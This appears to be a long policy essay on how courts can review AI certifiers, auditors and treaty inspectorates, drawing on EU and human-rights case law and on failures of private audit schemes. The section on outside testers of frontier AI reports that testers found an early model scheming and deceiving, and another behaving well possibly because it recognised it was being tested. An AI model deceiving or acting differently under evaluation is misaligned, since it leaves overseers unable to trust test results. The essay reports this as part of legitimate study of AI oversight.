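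The Court of Justice relied on the duty of EU states to provide effective legal protection, so the club did not need to meet the tests for attribution. The Court did not treat FIFA as part of any state, and it left the Belgian courts to decide whether FIFA's ban was lawful.

AI developers could use these rulings. If a notified body's standard contract sent every dispute to private arbitrators abroad, a developer refused a certificate could rely on Seraing to ask a court in an EU state to check the award against EU law. Its argument would be strongest if only one notified body could assess the product, because the Court's reasoning depended heavily on FIFA's power over everyone in football. A developer with ten notified bodies to choose from could more easily have avoided the clause. A competitor excluded by a private body's rules could make a similar claim if it had been forced into arbitration.

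The rejected applicant never had a contract with the certifier or the standards body, so she has no arbitral award for a judge to examine. The most useful part of Seraing for her is its more general point that EU law requires some route, direct or indirect, by which a court can effectively review a measure that infringes someone's EU rights, though not a direct action against every such measure. She could cite this if a German court refused to look beyond the regulator's decision to close her complaint. The regulator could reply that her discrimination claim against the employer already gives her a remedy, and a court would then have to decide whether that claim lets it review the standard at all.

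### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, also has a treaty specifically on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 requires states to apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". States must also address the risks from other private actors' AI activities, but may choose to do so by applying the treaty's main obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

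The convention's explanatory report includes testing and validation among the stages of an AI system's life, so the convention may cover certifiers as well as developers. Under the EU's July 2026 amendments, a notified body that assesses certain systems acts "on behalf of the Commission", which is very close to the wording of the convention's Article 3. This gives a claimant a better argument than Article 5 of the ILC's text does, because the claimant would not need to prove that certification was governmental.

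When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the main obligations, through the AI Act, to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them. The declaration, as reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, does not mention those who write standards or certify systems, so the EU seems not to have had them in mind. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed.

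Article 14 requires states to ensure that people whose human rights an AI system has violated have accessible and effective remedies, and enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But states owe these remedies only as far as their existing international obligations require and their own legal systems allow. The article may therefore add little for someone who has no claim under existing human-rights law. It also focuses on AI systems and decisions made with them, rather than on certificates.

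Article 26 requires each state to have one or more independent bodies, with adequate powers, expertise and money, to oversee compliance with the convention. States must also report regularly to a conference of the parties. The convention creates no court and no procedure for individual complaints. States are to settle disputes about its meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means.

None of this is in force yet. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins once this requirement is met. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and a month later the treaty had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). In mid-October the Dutch government had still recorded only the EU's ratification. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts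 towards the five but not the three. The treaty therefore cannot enter into force before February 2027.

### The UN's report on technical standards

In *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report to the Human Rights Council, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) said that laws that leave standards bodies to specify what legal requirements mean delegate regulatory functions, at least in practice. It said this delegation does not absolve states of their human-rights obligations. It also said states should not require companies to apply standards that would undermine human rights, and should disregard any standard incompatible with human-rights law.

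OHCHR also called for "meaningful accountability mechanisms, such as judicial review" where states delegate in this way, along with free public access to the standards and the documents behind them. Its recommendations to governments were less specific. It recommended that they ensure delegation complies with their obligations and everyone with an interest can take part, but it did not include a right to go to court among those recommendations.

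In OHCHR's view, standards bodies have responsibilities of their own because the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to organisations that act as businesses. They should study how their standards affect people and provide a way to appeal against decisions that fall short of their human-rights commitments. OHCHR found no standards body with such a procedure. ISO lets its member institutes appeal against committee decisions, but people harmed by a standard are not members. OHCHR suggested standards bodies could learn from a framework used by ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

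The report has led to more guidance but no new right of appeal. According to the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2023), the Human Rights Council passed a resolution in July 2023 recognising the need for a human-rights perspective in standard-setting, and gave OHCHR several new tasks, including advising states. *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025), a study that drew on OHCHR's consultations, proposes four "building blocks" for bringing human rights into standards work and leaves each standards organisation to adapt them to its own mandate.

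## Who reviews an oversight body created by treaty?

An international AI inspectorate would almost certainly have immunity from national courts, so anyone who objected to its findings would normally have to challenge what a government did with them. No such inspectorate exists yet, so the relevant law comes from other treaty bodies, such as those that freeze suspects' assets, grant patents and inspect chemical plants.

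### Existing bodies and proposals

The United Nations has two AI bodies, neither of which supervises anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments shared evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, gives them a place to discuss it.

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should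 be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Negotiators would still have to decide who hears complaints about the overseers.

China is leading an effort to set up a treaty organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese news report *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (Yicai, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

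Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. The organisation's functions include coordinating its members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, but not inspecting or licensing developers. It has a Council and a Secretariat but no court or appeals board. Magliveras thinks it could still produce binding rules. The agreement also lets companies donate to the organisation if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. If the organisation took on oversight, AI developers could help fund the body that oversees them.

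Other proposals would create inspectors. Robinson's 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency would have it start work under the UN by 2028, after talks between the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which describes the plan, warns that existing inspectorates have struggled to enforce agreements when relations between states are tense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have experts inspect AI activities. It would also let any member state raise concerns about another, through a dispute procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The possible consequences include tighter restrictions and the surrender of AI hardware. Companies own much of that hardware, but only states could start the procedure.

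### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a plan that needs far fewer foreign inspectors. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. It would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. One possible standard would require countries to license any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Illinois's audit law. Countries would also license the firms that train such models and the operators of large data centres.

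Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. They might have to impose the import bans to keep their own certificates. Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, sets safety standards, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that do not meet them.

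Under this plan, national regulators would deal with developers. Trager and colleagues chose this mainly because states with leading AI firms would fear that foreign inspectors might learn technical secrets, but it would also make review easier, since a developer refused a licence could sue its own regulator in its home courts. The organisation would monitor firms directly only in countries that asked it to because they could not afford to do so themselves. Those countries would still impose any penalties, but based on the organisation's findings.

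A decision to withdraw a country's certificate would be harder to challenge. Every developer in the country could lose its export markets, including those that had followed all the rules, yet the decision would concern only the state. A developer could contest an import ban in the courts of the country that imposed it, but if the ban depended only on whether the exporting country had a certificate, the judge would have little to examine.

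Trager and colleagues left open whether their proposed organisation should be part of the UN, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. A private non-profit would lack the immunity that treaties normally provide, but people suing it would have to show, as with a private auditor, that it owed them constitutional or human-rights duties. Governments have not adopted the plan, but the idea of verifying limits on AI still has support. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can independently audit.

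### Immunity from national courts

Governments give international organisations immunity so that the courts of one member cannot control a body that belongs to all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on its *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) for more than sixty years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a model agreement under which the organisation and its staff have the immunities they need to do their work, and separate treaty rules protect its inspectors during inspections. Human-rights treaties do not usually bind international organisations either, because most of these treaties are open only to states, although the EU has joined a few.

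The European Court of Human Rights considered the effect of immunity in Waite and Kennedy v Germany (1999). Two British programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt while formally employed by other firms. They claimed that German law had made them Agency employees, but the German courts dismissed the case because the Agency had immunity. The European Court held that states could not escape their duties under the European Convention on Human Rights by handing work to an organisation and making it immune. An important factor was whether the men had another reasonable way to protect their rights. They could go to the Agency's independent appeals board or sue the firms that had hired them out, so Germany had not violated their right to a court.

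Under that ruling, an AI inspectorate with a good appeals board could probably keep its immunity in Europe, and one without such a board might keep it too. In 2013 the same court rejected a complaint by relatives of men killed in the Srebrenica massacre, after their case against the UN failed in the Dutch courts. It held that the lack of any alternative remedy did not automatically make the UN's immunity a violation.

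A treaty body may fail to provide a remedy it has promised. The UN's immunity treaty requires it to arrange ways of settling private claims. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. Some victims sued in New York, where a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the UN remained immune even if it had broken its duty to provide another way to settle their claims.

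The US Supreme Court limited immunity for some international organisations in Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019). The Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their air, land and water. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, and the Corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. The justices held, seven to one, that it meant the immunity governments have now, which does not cover lawsuits based on commercial activity in the United States. The villagers eventually lost because the lower courts decided that their case was based on what had happened in India.

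Jam would be of little help to someone suing an AI inspectorate, because inspecting a developer under a treaty is not commercial activity. The Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant wider immunity than the statute does. The ruling might matter if the organisation sold its services, for example by charging companies for voluntary checks.

### When a government carries out the decision

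An organisation's immunity does not extend to a government that acts on its decisions. Bosphorus v Ireland (2005) concerned an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from Yugoslavia's national carrier. Ireland seized it at Dublin in 1993 under an EU regulation that carried out UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ireland was responsible for the seizure, but it presumed that a state respects the Convention if it does only what an organisation's rules require and the organisation protects rights about as well as the Convention does. A claimant can defeat this presumption of equivalent protection by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case. The airline could not show this, because the EU's own courts had already considered the seizure.

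The presumption does not apply if the state had a choice, so a regulator that merely took an inspector's report into account would have to defend its decision in full. If a treaty obliged the regulator to follow the report, the Strasbourg court would ask how well the inspectorate protected developers, and an inspectorate with no independent appeals board would probably fail that test.

In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his money without showing him any evidence. In Kadi (2008), the Court of Justice refused to review the Security Council's decision but held that it had to fully review whether the EU's own regulation respected fundamental rights, even though the regulation only did what the UN required. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi. The Commission then gave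 him a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time, holding that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one of the reasons given. By then the UN had taken him off its list.

The Strasbourg court dealt with a similar problem in Al-Dulimi v Switzerland (2016). The Security Council had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services and ordered states to seize the assets of people on the list. Switzerland moved to confiscate his money, and its highest court refused to examine whether he belonged on the list. The Strasbourg court held by 15 votes to 2 that national courts must at least make sure a listing is not arbitrary, unless a UN resolution clearly excludes judicial review. It did not decide whether the UN offered equivalent protection. Checking for arbitrariness is a much lighter review than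 Kadi requires, and states could try to avoid even that by writing an explicit exclusion into an AI treaty.

British judges reached a related result under domestic law in 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down Treasury measures that froze terrorist suspects' assets to comply with UN resolutions. The court found that Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to override basic rights. Parliament responded by passing a new law on freezing such assets. A similar challenge to a decision to block an AI model would depend on how clearly the statute implementing the treaty authorised the decision.

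### Who is responsible under international law?

The International Law Commission, which wrote the standard rules on state responsibility, adopted a parallel set in 2011, the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations. Under these, an inspector's acts count as the organisation's own, even if the inspector exceeds their authority. If a state lends an expert to the organisation, whichever of the two has effective control over the expert's conduct is responsible for it.

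This rule can leave a claimant with nobody to sue. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint about an unexploded bomb that had killed a boy in Kosovo, in an area where French troops were serving under a UN mandate. It decided that clearing the bombs was the UN's responsibility and rejected the case against France, because the Convention does not bind the UN. A developer's claim against France could fail for the same reason if a French expert on loan to the inspectorate copied the developer's files while working under the inspectorate's direction.

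Under Article 17, an organisation is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by ordering its members to commit an act that would be unlawful if the organisation committed it. It is also responsible if it authorises such an act and a member commits it because of that authorisation. Both rules apply even if the member states broke no rule of their own. If an AI organisation ordered its members to seize a company's models without a hearing, a claimant relying on Article 17 would have to show that the organisation itself had a duty to give a hearing, perhaps under customary law or its founding treaty.

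Article 61 deals with the reverse, in which a state uses an organisation to avoid one of its own duties. It applies if the state takes advantage of the organisation's powers to cause it to do something that would have been a breach if the state had done it. For example, a government that could not lawfully copy a foreign developer's files might persuade the inspectorate's board to have inspectors copy them. The Commission's commentary says that circumvention implies an intention to avoid the duty, so merely joining an organisation that later behaves badly is not enough. Intention would be very hard to prove if the board voted in private.

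Neither article gives a developer or an affected person the right to bring a case in court. The articles are not a treaty, the Commission admitted that it had little practice to base them on, and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. A claimant could still cite Article 61 in a human-rights case against a member state.

### Constitutional limits on treaty bodies

In the United States, a treaty body's decisions do not automatically become law. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the member states approved at their meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed more of the pesticide than those decisions permitted. In NRDC v. EPA (2006),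 the D.C. Circuit held that decisions taken after the Senate had approved the treaty were political commitments, not law that courts could enforce. The court said that treating them as law would mean Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

A developer can use the ruling to resist new treaty standards that Congress has not adopted, but it hinders people who want a court to enforce such standards, as the NRDC did. The court did accept that the NRDC had standing, meaning it could sue. The group's expert estimated that the extra pesticide would cause skin cancer in about one person in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among its nearly half a million members, and the court found this harm sufficient. A large organisation could use similar statistics to challenge a weak AI safety rule, although estimating the risk from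 a particular model would be far harder.

Treaty inspectors must also respect the Constitution's limits on searches. OPCW inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and the 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which a judge grants on proof that the treaty covers the site and that officials selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The President may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

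The same law deals with immunity in a way that an AI treaty could copy. Owners can sue the United States if the inspectors take their property or commit a tort, and the government can then try to recover the money from those responsible. If an inspector stole a company's trade secrets, the company could sue a defendant without immunity. The law protects the owners of inspected plants well, but does nothing for people living nearby who think the inspectors missed something.

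The European Patent Office in Munich, a body created by treaty, grants and revokes patents, and those who lose can appeal to boards within the same organisation. Several companies complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the boards were not independent enough to provide the judicial protection that Germany's constitution guarantees. In November 2022 the court rejected the complaints as inadmissible. It could not hear complaints directly against the Office, because the Office is not a German public authority. But the court confirmed that Germany's government and parliament must work to ensure that an organisation to which they transfer powers maintains a minimum standard of rights protection. The companies had not shown that the boards fell generally and clearly below that standard, particularly after a 2016 reform made them more independent of the Office's management.

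German judges would therefore probably not overturn individual decisions by an AI licensing body with reasonably independent appeal boards, even mistaken ones. A body with no appeal procedure would be more vulnerable to challenge, but a claimant would have to attack the whole system and argue that German politicians were at fault for tolerating it.

### An inspector's report and a blocked model

Suppose an AI treaty creates an inspectorate with full immunity. An inspector visits a developer and reports that the developer has not properly protected its newest model against theft, and the national regulator forbids the model's release. The table shows where someone could challenge each decision, assuming Congress gave the developer the same protections as chemical companies.

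| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| To enter the developer's premises | The developer can refuse consent, and a judge decides whether to issue a warrant | The developer can challenge the national order that lets the inspector in |
| To report the developer as non-compliant | No court; only an appeal inside the inspectorate, if the treaty provides one | No court; only an appeal inside the inspectorate, if the treaty provides one |
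| To block the model | Federal court, against the regulator | National court, or the EU's General Court if the AI Office imposed the block |
| To take no action after a favourable report | Courts presume that they cannot review it | National court, if the claimant has standing |

In Europe, the developer's best argument would come from Kadi. The regulator could not justify the block by citing the inspector's report alone, even if the treaty made the report binding. It would need evidence for at least one of its reasons, such as a log showing that outsiders could reach the model's files. To protect its sources or methods, the inspectorate might refuse to hand over the log, and without other evidence the court should annul the block. If the developer lost in the national courts, it could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court might consider only whether the block was arbitrary.

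In the United States, the developer would argue that the regulator had acted arbitrarily by adopting the report without examining it, and could also demand to see the evidence. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit considered a case in which the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up several wind farms on national-security grounds, and held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. If Congress had required the regulator to block any model that the inspectorate criticised, the developer could add that Congress had given away its power. The private nondelegation doctrine would not directly apply, because the inspectorate is not private. The Supreme Court has never settled how far Congress may delegate to an international body.

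The developer would be in a worse position if the inspectorate published its report and the regulator did nothing. Customers and insurers might abandon the model, but the developer would have no government decision to challenge in court. It could ask its government to raise the matter with the inspectorate, but the government could refuse, perhaps because it had supplied the information behind the report. Even the developer, which normally has the best access to a court, would therefore face an accountability gap.

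A competitor that thought the inspector had been too lenient with a rival would be in much the same position as if a private auditor had done the inspection. It could challenge the regulator's decision to license the rival's model, but in the United States it would struggle if the regulator had made no decision.

Suppose the inspector wrongly approves the model's security, and criminals steal the model and use it to empty a pensioner's bank account. The pensioner could sue the developer for negligence, though the developer would cite the favourable report. The inspectorate would be immune, and a European court could well regard the claim against the developer as a reasonable alternative to suing the inspectorate under Waite and Kennedy. A case against the state would have to show that the state had failed to protect the pensioner from a danger it knew or should have known about, and the state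 could answer that it had relied on the inspectors.

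## How well have private auditors and certifiers performed?

Reliance on outside inspectors is a good defense for a state only if such inspectors are usually reliable. Some private auditors and certifiers go wrong because they want to please the client who pays them, others because they lack the skill or a clear standard to apply, and others because they cannot see the evidence they need. Judicial review is poorly suited to catching most of these errors because judges seldom check a decision-maker's measurements.

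### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

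Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the factories, picked at random, they assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

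The other factories kept the old system, and their auditors reported only 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit. When the engineers took the same measurements, 59% were above it. The auditors had reported nearly three-quarters of their readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

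The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the reformed factories, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms. The reforms also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others, a modest difference given how widely readings varied. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

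Because Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped on their own, but the researchers had not randomised that step. The reform also had a forceful regulator behind it, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the study. The more honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

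Gujarat's High Court created the scheme, and factory owners later unsuccessfully asked the same court to scrap it. Litigation did not reveal the false readings, because a report that puts a factory just under the limit looks lawful. Finding the fraud took a second measurement. Illinois's audit law requires no comparable check, and it lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Repeating an AI audit would also be harder than taking another air sample, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

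### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, New York City's hiring-audit law, gives the auditor a narrow task. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the rate at which the hiring program selects applicants and divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. If a program selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio but, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law does not require the employer to act on a low one. The calculation leaves out age and disability.

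Even for this simple audit, the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules also did not specify whether to test the program alone or the whole hiring process around it. A program could therefore look fair in an audit even if the recruiters who used its rankings treated some groups worse.

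Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer with no audit on its website might be ignoring the law or might not use such software.

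In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

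The department had received only two complaints in those two years, but this is weak evidence that applicants were content. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, and the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI (100 Percent Bronx, 2025, a local blog that carried the Comptroller's announcement).

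The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. It is not yet clear whether Levine will spend the new money on audits of hiring tools.

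The main problem in New York was that employers could avoid the audit altogether by deciding that the law did not apply, and the department seldom checked. An applicant would have had trouble changing this in court, because judges rarely order an agency to enforce a law against a particular company.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. It bars auditors that sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and it bans fees that depend on the result. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them.

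The auditors caught errors. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 reports and found that only Wikipedia's had no significant criticism. Deloitte used the fashion retailer Zalando's own methods and data to recalculate figures the company had published, and got different numbers. Deloitte also concluded that Booking.com met 33 of its 80 applicable requirements, and could not reach a conclusion on another 30. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not check the published figures on content moderation because the company had not documented the systems that produced them. Before the Act, platforms could publish such figures without anyone checking them.

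Auditors did less well where the law was vague. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY's contract with Meta ruled out any opinion on how to interpret the law. EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined this as at least seven violations in a year. EY reported Facebook's definitions without saying whether any of them was too lenient. At YouTube, EY expressly declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms.

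Large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a user's behaviour and interests. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed, but EY did not mention the problem. In October 2025 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won a court order in Amsterdam that required Meta to keep users' choice in place. The judge decided what the law required, a question that EY's contract excluded. Because the case was against Meta, EY's opinion did not change.

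Auditors also applied very different standards of proof. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for three duties that involve algorithms. KPMG said it lacked the evidence to judge whether TikTok's settings had changed users' recommendations properly throughout the year, and gave a negative conclusion. EY wrote that it had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell children from adults, and gave a positive conclusion without publishing a method or error rate.

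An auditor that admits doubt may therefore make its client look worse than an auditor that sounds confident would. The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may describe more thorough tests. Still, the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar pattern in eight reports on how influencers disclose advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, but they all concluded that the platform had complied.

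The clearest sign of pressure on auditors comes from X, formerly Twitter. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to withhold many of their opinions on matters that the European Commission is already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason. FTI Consulting, X's auditor, ignored the advice. It was the only auditor in the first round to find that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

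X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO belongs to the industry group. It withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating and addressed its report to X's directors (BDO, 2025). X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and FTI had made at least one mistake in X's favour, finding that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access. In Gujarat, the lottery had prevented factories from replacing critical auditors.

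In the second round of audits, in late 2025, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which is one of the auditors. But 19 of the 21 services that had published reports still received at least one negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Nobody can tell from these figures whether platforms improved or auditors became more lenient, because no independent body repeats a sample of the tests.

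A court could settle whether auditors may leave a duty out of an audit while the Commission investigates the platform's compliance with it. Holznagel argues that the Act makes no exception for duties under investigation. But a user bringing that case would have no contract with the auditor and no decision to challenge, and platforms have little reason to object when their auditors give no opinion.

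### Outside testers of frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models have also let outsiders test them, mostly by choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", which is much more access than outsiders had in earlier tests.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI gave METR more internal information than usual, but its communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything in the report.

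Outside testers have found serious problems. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. Anthropic had admitted the testers voluntarily, and no law required it to follow or publish their advice. If it had ignored the advice and kept it private, a court would have had no decision to review.

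Later that year Apollo tested another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it was probably being tested. The model rarely deceived anyone, but Apollo could not rule out that it behaved well partly because it had recognised the test. The problem is the testers' competence rather than their incentives, so paying them from a central fund or letting them sue for access would not solve it. They need better methods, which they have to develop while the models also improve.

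### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The builders had covered the tower with panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Much of the public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concerns organisations that had tested, certified or accredited the products on the walls.

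Arconic, which made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, had tests from 2005 that showed how badly they burned when folded into box shapes called cassettes, the form used on most of the tower. It concealed those results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier of building products, which in 2008 issued a certificate that made the panels look safer than they were. The inquiry into the fire blamed Arconic for deliberate concealment, but it also found that the Board had been incompetent and had failed to manage the conflict between keeping its paying customers and examining their products rigorously.

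The insulation behind the panels had a similar history. Its maker, Celotex, passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it added to the test wall but didn't mention in its marketing. The inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, the formerly public laboratory that ran the test, were complicit. A body representing local councils' building inspectors then certified the insulation without properly checking Celotex's claims.

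The government had appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the country's only national accreditation body, and it was supposed to make sure that such organisations were competent. The inquiry found that its assessments lacked rigour, that it did not always follow up the failings it noticed, and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. The certifier had likewise trusted the manufacturer. The architects and contractors who chose the materials each thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

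Judicial review would probably not have prevented this. Residents of the tower had complained about fire safety for years, but they had not seen the concealed test results, and without them the certificates seemed sound. A court would have been most likely to review UKAS's decisions, given its official role, but a claimant would have needed evidence that its assessments were careless. That evidence came out only because the inquiry could compel documents and testimony.

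The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator issue the certificates itself. In 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to give it that job, arguing that a regulator that certified products would have a conflict of interest when it policed them. This objection is reasonable and would apply equally to a public agency that both certified AI systems and investigated complaints about them.

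### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification of their own designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a unit of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. By late 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the US transport department's inspector general. It approved the aircraft in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

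In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

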